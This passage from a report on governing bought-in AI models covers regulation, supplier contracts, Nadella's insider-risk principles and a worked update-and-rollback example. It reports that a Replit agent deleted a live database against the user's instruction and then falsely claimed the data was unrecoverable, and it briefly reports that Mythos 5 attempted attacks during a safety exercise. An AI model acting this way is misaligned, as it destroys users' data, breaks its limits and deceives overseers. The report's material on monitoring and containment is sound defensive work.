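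Companies cannot rely on these high-risk rules yet. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The last two dates in the table are the new dates for high-risk systems, as given by the leasing industry association Leaseurope.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation duties for newly released general-purpose models |
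| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties by the AI Office |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

A company that signs a three-year contract today for a high-risk use should include the Article 25 terms, because the rules will take effect before the contract ends.

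### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a capable model trained more efficiently can fall outside it. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report with each new or substantially modified model. In the report, they must state the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarise their risk assessments, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

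Under SB 53, "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most problems that worry a business customer are far smaller, including the version of GPT-4o that flattered users and Anthropic's serving faults of August 2025. The law does not entitle customers to be told when a supplier changes a filter or what data the developer trained on.

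Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the state keeps the reports confidential and publishes only an anonymised annual summary. Developers can also redact trade secrets from their public documents. Customers therefore have to take the published framework on trust. They have some protection because the law safeguards whistleblowers and sets penalties of up to $1 million for false statements, although only the state's attorney general can seek those penalties.

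New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes the same approach but sets a shorter deadline. Large developers will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to do so. Customers will then have better evidence than a developer's own account of its safety work. However, the audits cannot show which serving configuration answered a particular customer's requests, especially if the customer bought the model from a reseller.

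### The federal government as a buyer

US federal agencies get information from AI suppliers mainly through their purchasing rules. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to require suppliers to give notice before adding new AI features or components to a government system. In December 2025 it issued further instructions on large language models to implement President Trump's order against "woke AI", which require agencies to get a usage policy, a model or system card, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers.

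An agency that needs to know more can ask about the developer's training, system prompts, content filters and bias tests, and about changes a reseller has made to the product. The budget office tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the weights, so they too depend largely on the supplier's account, though they can run their own tests on the finished service. A private company has no right to the same package but can ask for it, since any supplier that sells to the government has already had to prepare one.

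Agencies also face bans on particular developers. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek's technology off their computer systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). An agency can easily remove a product that carries DeepSeek's name, but to find a renamed derivative it needs either truthful disclosure from the maker or access to the model's weights.

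### Proposals to expose Chinese models

The two House committees that investigated American companies' use of Chinese models made 12 recommendations in November 2026, several of them about disclosure. The committees want a standard for documenting where models come from, and an AI bill of materials. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the bill of materials is meant to help buyers identify the models behind a product and trace their origins.

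These proposals, which are not law, would also bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the federal ban would include a narrow waiver process.

The case for better records is sound because companies can download open-weight models without an invoice, so neither customers nor the government can count Chinese models by looking at what companies spend. But a bill of materials would not have helped in every case the committees raise, because an attacker would not have disclosed which model they used. For example, the committees cite as an early warning a series of break-ins at South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

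The Trump administration has considered a narrower measure that would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to three people cited in *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story of 18 November 2026 carried by the Jerusalem Post. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed the plan, which aims to discourage use of the models through publicity without restricting them. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

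Airbnb defended its practice but did not object to the plan. It said that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it runs its few Chinese models, all open, only through approved American service providers. Outsiders cannot check these claims. Airbnb did not say whether "overwhelmingly" refers to requests, spending or the number of models, which could give very different shares.

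The Chinese embassy objected, saying that Beijing opposes politicising trade and technology, that doing so would "only stifle global AI advances", and that China would protect its companies' rights.

Supporters of open models had made a broader case in July, before either proposal. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports on a joint statement by 32 companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Hugging Face. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and lawmakers not to treat ordinary distillation as theft. They argued that open weights reduce dependence on any one supplier and let more people find and fix faults. Many of them sell open models or the chips and services that run those models.

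The statement argues against bans more than against disclosure. It accepts that modified versions of open models are hard to trace, which is a reason for better records.

Any disclosure rule would have to specify whether models of mixed origin, such as Nvidia's Qwen-based Nemotron models, count as Chinese. Companies that buy finished products would also need a right to ask suppliers which model each product uses.

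### What banks have to obtain

EU banks already have such a right. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers almost any technology service that a financial company buys on a continuing basis. That would normally include a model reached through an endpoint. The bank must keep a register of its contracts for these services. Contracts for services that support a "critical or important" function must include:

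- unrestricted rights for the bank and its supervisor to inspect and audit the supplier
- notice of any development that could materially affect the service
- conditions for using subcontractors
- a transition period during which the supplier keeps the service running while the bank moves elsewhere

If a bank assessed loan applications with a closed model, for example, its auditors could ask to see records of which weights each server had loaded and when they changed. Few other customers can check a supplier's answers about a closed model in this way. DORA lets the bank use certificates and shared audits, but not rely on them alone indefinitely. It does not require attestation or any other technical proof, so the audit depends on the quality of the supplier's logs and the auditors' ability to read them.

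For critical functions, the bank must also identify the subcontractors that effectively support the service, and its supplier must warn it of material changes in time for it to object. The bank's records should therefore show the whole chain, for example from the bank through a software vendor to a cloud company and a model developer. EU supervisors directly oversee the technology suppliers that the financial system depends on most. Their first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI developer.

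Supervisors also expect banks to test outside models themselves. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks covered by its model-risk rules to make sure that a supplier has validated its model to the bank's own standards. The banks are then expected to validate their own use of the model and keep monitoring the results. A bank that can't get enough information about a closed model may have to limit how it uses the model or do more testing to compensate.

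In 2011, American supervisors similarly told banks to ask suppliers for test results and to plan for a purchased model becoming unavailable. Their revised guidance of April 2026 does not cover generative AI or agents, so banks have less specific instructions for the models that change most often. Banks still have a general duty to manage the risks of outside suppliers.

Credit assessment shows how the EU rules combine. National Law Review lists it among the high-risk uses whose rules the EU postponed to December 2027. An EU bank that builds its own credit assessment system on someone else's model can already use its DORA audit rights. From December 2027, it can also demand the written agreement under Article 25.

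### What standard contracts promise

Most other companies buy on the supplier's standard terms. The table compares three large suppliers, using their public terms and documentation from 2025 and 2026. These change often, so a buyer should save a dated copy.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before retiring a generally available model | Six months | 60 days | Six months |
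| Audit rights | Data protection | Data protection | Data protection, through Amazon's own outside auditors |
| Limit on liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months for the service at fault |
| Sub-suppliers disclosed | Firms that handle personal data | Firms that handle personal data | Firms that handle personal data |

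A customer can easily check whether it received notice of a model's retirement. Facchini's review of public contracts found that customers get much less protection against changes to a model that stays available.

The audit rights and lists of sub-suppliers reveal little about the model itself, because they exist largely to meet the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. A company that processes personal data for a customer must tell the customer which other firms handle the data and must allow audits of how it protects that data. A customer can therefore learn which cloud company stores its shoppers' messages, but it has no similar right to learn who labelled the training data, which model the supplier started from or whether the weights have changed. Suppliers usually answer audit requests with a security auditor's report, which doesn't cover those questions either.

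The liability limit can leave a customer with most of the loss. Suppose the shoe shop pays €2,000 a month for its model. After an unannounced change, the assistant approves 1,000 unjustified refunds of €50, each too small to need staff approval. The shop loses €50,000, but under terms like these it could recover at most €24,000. It might recover nothing, because suppliers also disclaim responsibility for the accuracy of a model's answers.

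A customer with more bargaining power can ask for better terms. *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, written for manufacturers by the law firm Foley, gives the example of an inspection tool that starts missing defects after its vendor updates the model. Without records of the model, data and software, the manufacturer may be unable to find the cause. Foley advises customers to require notice of material changes before they reach production, and to make the vendor guarantee that its bill of materials is materially accurate and complete. The vendor should also be required to get the same information from its own suppliers. If the vendor can't reveal something, the customer can ask for a review by an independent expert.

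Foley also warns that a vendor's own statements may not be enough in a serious lawsuit or investigation. Customers should therefore prefer promises that they can test:

| Promise to ask for | How the customer can check it |
|---|---|
| The supplier names the model that answered each request | Log the name and compare a sample of answers with a trusted copy or endpoint |
| The supplier gives notice before it changes weights, system prompts or filters | Regularly compare new answers with those from the day of approval |
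| The supplier does not lower the numerical precision | Recompute some answers if the weights are open; otherwise hard to detect |
| The supplier runs weights with a stated hash | Only on a server that offers attestation |
| The supplier names every base model and every model used for distillation | An independent expert can compare the weights, but distillation stays largely a matter of trust |

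The contract should also explicitly allow these tests, since a developer may mistake an audit for distillation. A clause that lets the customer test from its normal account, without disclosing the prompts in advance, reduces that risk and prevents the supplier from preparing for the tests.

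## Running a model that cannot be fully verified

A company that runs every available check will still have open questions about its model. It can restrict what the model can do, so that misjudging the model causes only limited damage. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued for this approach in an essay published on 10 October 2026.

### Nadella's case for treating a model as an insider

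Nadella (2026) observes in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines of code, but can't trace a model's answer to particular training data or weights. Companies nevertheless give models their most sensitive data and let them take important actions. Nadella argues that a supplier's assurances don't relieve a company of responsibility for those actions, and that companies should "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

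Security staff use "insider risk" for the harm that employees and contractors can do with the access their company has given them. Nadella argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, though he doesn't claim that models are malicious. Companies have long managed this risk in people by giving each person an identity, limiting their privileges and logging what they do. Nadella sets aside the harder problem of alignment, which is how to make a model pursue the goals its makers intend.

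Nadella says developers must keep a model's reasoning readable, but he doesn't think companies can depend on it, because nobody yet knows how to make it reliably match what the model is doing. Companies can also use one model to test another, though he warns that this may only produce "nested black boxes". They therefore have to enforce limits on the model from outside it. Nadella traces this to a security principle from the 1970s, that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions.

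The table lists his seven principles, with an example of how the online shoe shop could apply each to its support assistant.

| Principle | What Nadella asks for | What the shop could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model diversity | No model is the only one behind an important outcome, or checks its own work | Have another developer's model review unusual refunds |
| Observation | Every meaningful action leaves a tamper-proof record that people can read | Log each refund in its own software |
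| Verifiability | Constant tests of the whole system, including failures and attacks | Replay saved conversations every week |
| Independent controls | The company decides what a model can reach and do | Keep the payment password away from the model |
| Independent audit | No model controls both the system and the evidence about it | Compare the log with the bank's payment records |
| Containment | Assume that an attacker already controls the model; let an authorised person stop it mid-task | Install a switch that disables refunds |
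| Incident disclosure | Tell those affected, and share what failed | Inform customers, and require the same of suppliers |

### Permissions, logs and a stop switch

Suppose the assistant outputs an instruction to refund €45. The instruction goes to a small conventional program, which checks that the order belongs to the logged-in shopper, that the boots cost at least €45 and that nobody has already refunded them. It also checks that the day's automatic refunds are below €1,000. It pays only if every check passes, using a password that the model never receives.

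With this daily limit, unjustified refunds cost the shop at most €1,000 for each day it fails to notice the problem, whichever model it uses and however often that model fails. But on a busy day, some honest customers have to wait for a member of staff.

Operating systems can enforce limits on an agent too. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes "execution containers". A developer lists what an agent may not do, and Windows enforces the list while the agent runs. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* adds that companies can filter an agent's access to files and networks, label its activity so that staff can tell it from the user's own, and require a person to confirm sensitive actions. Confirmation works best when requests are rare, because people who approve hundreds a day soon stop reading them.

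The shop's own software should write the log, since a model's summary of what it did may be wrong. To make tampering visible, the software can include in each entry a hash of the one before:

*h*ᵢ = hash(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entry *i*)

If someone alters an old entry, its hash changes, and so does every later one. The shop can send the latest hash to an outside party each day, so that nobody can rebuild the chain without being noticed. This shows that the entries have not changed since the hash was sent, but not that they were complete, so the shop also needs the bank's records.

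A stop switch should revoke the agent's credentials and block its pending actions, rather than send the model a request to stop. The shop also has to decide what happens to half-finished work, such as a refund that the bank has paid but the order system has not recorded. Someone with the authority to use the switch must be on duty whenever the agent is running.

None of these controls would stop the assistant from giving a shopper bad advice. Permissions limit actions, but for many products the main risk is in the text the model writes.

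### Where the comparison with an employee fails

Nadella repeated his argument in November 2026 at a Commonwealth Bank event in Sydney. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, extends the comparison by noting that a brilliant analyst at a bank doesn't automatically get signing rights on the treasury account. Banks treat what someone may authorise as separate from how capable they are, and record those permissions in an audited register. The same reasoning applies well to models, because a high benchmark score is no reason to give a model access to payments.

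A second copy of the same model is less useful for a second opinion than an independent reviewer, because both copies have the same weights and so tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves 1% of refund claims. If a second reviewer is just as accurate and makes mistakes independently, both will wrongly approve the same claim in 0.01% of cases. If the second reviewer is a copy that repeats 60% of the first one's errors, both will be wrong in 0.6% of cases, which is 60 times as often.

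A second model bought from another company may still share the first model's failures. Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so a company that used one to check the other might get a much less independent check than it would expect from two separate brands. An organisation can test for this by giving both models the same saved tasks and counting how often both fail on the same task.

An employee also builds up a record over years as the same person, whereas a supplier can replace a hosted model overnight under the same name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Such a change affects every conversation at once, while a careless employee affects only their own work. The company should therefore grant permissions to a particular tested version, and withdraw some of them if it detects a change.

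Insider-risk programmes also rely on deterrence. Employees know they can lose their jobs or go to prison, but a company can't discipline a model, so it has to rely more on limits and logs.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the programming company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it ran commands that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data. Lemkin, who described the episode publicly as it happened, tried anyway and got the data back.

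Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began separating each customer's development database, where programmers try things out, from the live one. It also promised a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss changes but not make them.

| Limit | Likely effect in this case |
|---|---|
| An instruction to the agent | Lemkin gave one, and it failed |
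| No write access to the live database | Prevents the deletion |
| A person's approval for destructive commands, enforced by other software | Prevents it, if the person reads the request |
| Backups that the agent can't reach | Make the deletion reversible |
| A log independent of the agent | Shows quickly what happened, but doesn't prevent it |
| A stop switch | Probably too slow |

The stop switch is little help here because deleting a database can take seconds. It is more useful against harm that accumulates, such as a long series of wrong refunds. The false statement about recovery supports Nadella's demand for evidence that doesn't come from the model, since a customer who believed the statement might have given up on data that still existed.

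Network limits matter for agents that can reach the internet. Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during the UK AI Security Institute's exercise in July 2026. A rule allowing connections only to the exercise's own machines would presumably have blocked the attempt.

### One update, from arrival to rollback

Suppose Heron Labs releases a new version of Heron-27B, the invented model behind the shop's assistant. The shop repeats its fine-tuning to produce Boots-Support 1.4, the replacement for version 1.3. Before anyone runs a test, the head of customer service writes down the results the new version must achieve, because it would be tempting to lower the standard after weeks of work.

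An engineer checks the developer's signature on version 1.4, records the hashes and settings, and blocks the new version's access to the refund tool. The engineer then runs versions 1.3 and 1.4 in a sandbox on 1,000 past conversations, with personal details removed. Version 1.4 passes if it fails at most ten more conversations than 1.3 and never tries to refund another customer's order.

In the first run, the new version fails on 31 conversations that the old one handles correctly, and the old one fails on 18 that the new one handles correctly. The difference is 13, so version 1.4 doesn't pass. If the two were equally good, each of those 49 conversations would be a coin toss, and 31 or more would go against the new version only about 4% of the time. The engineer finds that 1.4 misreads the format of delivery dates, and rewrites the system prompt. The second run uses 1,000 conversations that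 weren't in the first, because a prompt adjusted to fit the first set would look better on it than it really is. This time the new version alone fails on 22 and the old one alone on 20, so the new version passes.

The shop now sends 5% of its shoppers, chosen at random, to version 1.4. That is about 170 conversations a day, and staff approve every refund. Staff normally correct 8% of the assistant's conversations. If the figure for 1.4 is above 10% after two weeks, the shop will go back to 1.3. After one day, the measured rate would typically be off by two percentage points through chance alone, but after two weeks and 2,300 conversations the error falls to about 0.6 points. The trial ends at once if the assistant reveals another customer's data, because that failure is too serious to wait for the two-week result.

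| Stage | What the shop logs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Hashes, signature, settings, prompt version, who installed it | The engineer, who can reject it |
| Saved tasks | Every answer from both versions, the thresholds and the date they were set | The head of customer service |
| 5% of shoppers | The version behind each conversation, tool requests, blocked actions, staff corrections | Anyone on duty can end the trial |
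| Promotion | The results, and the names of those who approved them | The head of customer service and a second manager who did not build the update |
| Rollback | The reason, the time, and which conversations version 1.4 handled | Anyone on duty, without asking first |

One person can stop 1.4, but promoting it takes two people, because an unnecessary rollback does the shop much less harm than a bad release. After promotion, the shop raises 1.4's share of conversations in steps and keeps 1.3 ready for another month. Rolling back only changes which model answers from then on, so to correct what 1.4 has already done, staff have to find its conversations in the log and review them.

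A customer of a closed model can follow the same steps if the supplier offers the old and new snapshots side by side. When a supplier changes a model without notice, the new version handles all the traffic from the start. The best the shop can do is repeat its saved tasks daily, send all refunds to staff as soon as the results shift, and restore the assistant's permission once the model passes again. Until then, the shop can use a fallback model if it has tested one.

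### Microsoft sells the brakes

Nadella's advice also suits Microsoft's business. In May 2026 the company made Agent 365 generally available, which keeps a register of a customer's agents and controls their access to data and websites. It costs $15 a month for each person who manages, sponsors or uses agents (Microsoft, 2026). The execution containers became generally available in the same week as Nadella's essay, but *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that policies for managing them through Intune, Microsoft's device management tool, were still to come.

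Even model diversity benefits Microsoft, because its cloud hosts models from several developers. Quartz (2026) reports that Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic, which pledged to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

The most serious criticism comes from The Business Index's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Tells Businesses to Treat AI as an Insider Threat* (2026), which argues that "the cost and liability now sit with buyers", who must build the emergency brake for a product Microsoft sells them. Standard contracts support this complaint, because they typically limit a supplier's liability to a year's fees. Heer's *Satya Nadella and Marc Benioff, Toadies* (2026) objects only to the essay's use of "Super Intelligence", which he considers an attempt to please the Trump administration.

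Nadella asks suppliers to keep models' reasoning readable, which only developers can do, and to disclose implementation details that change how agents behave while running. If suppliers followed this disclosure principle, customers would learn about many of the unannounced changes they now have to detect themselves. But his essay includes no penalty for suppliers that don't follow it.

A commercial motive doesn't make the advice wrong, and companies can apply much of it without buying Agent 365. According to Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026), an ordinary Microsoft cloud subscription already includes the agent register and the ability to block or delete agents. The shop can enforce its refund limit with a few lines of its own code. However, a company that buys its model, agent software, permissions and logs from one supplier still depends on that supplier for all of them, even though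 it has separated them technically. It should keep at least a copy of the logs elsewhere.

### How many companies have such controls

The available figures measure these habits only indirectly. IBM's 2025 study covered 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of that group lacked proper access controls for AI. Of the organisations with an AI governance policy, only 34% regularly checked for unapproved AI tools. Organisations that have had a breach may be worse prepared than others, so these figures can't be assumed to apply to businesses in general.

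Companies' inventories of the AI they run seem to be patchy. Microsoft writes that many agents run "unmanaged and outside of traditional governance", but it gives no count and sells the tool that finds them. Neely, also without figures, asserts that most companies using AI have no register of what their models may authorise. Some large companies do know what they run. DoorDash, for example, could give congressional investigators a count.

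The closest measure of how often organisations test updates first is PyPI's estimate that up to half of LiteLLM package installations updated automatically, which leaves no time for a trial. Companies may be more careful with models than with packages, but if they use an alias for a model, the supplier switches them to the new version.

Whether a company can stop an agent depends partly on where the agent runs. When Agent 365 went on sale, it could list agents on Amazon's and Google's clouds, but Microsoft said the ability to start, stop and delete them there was coming "soon". A company with agents on several clouds therefore still needed a separate way to stop them on each one.
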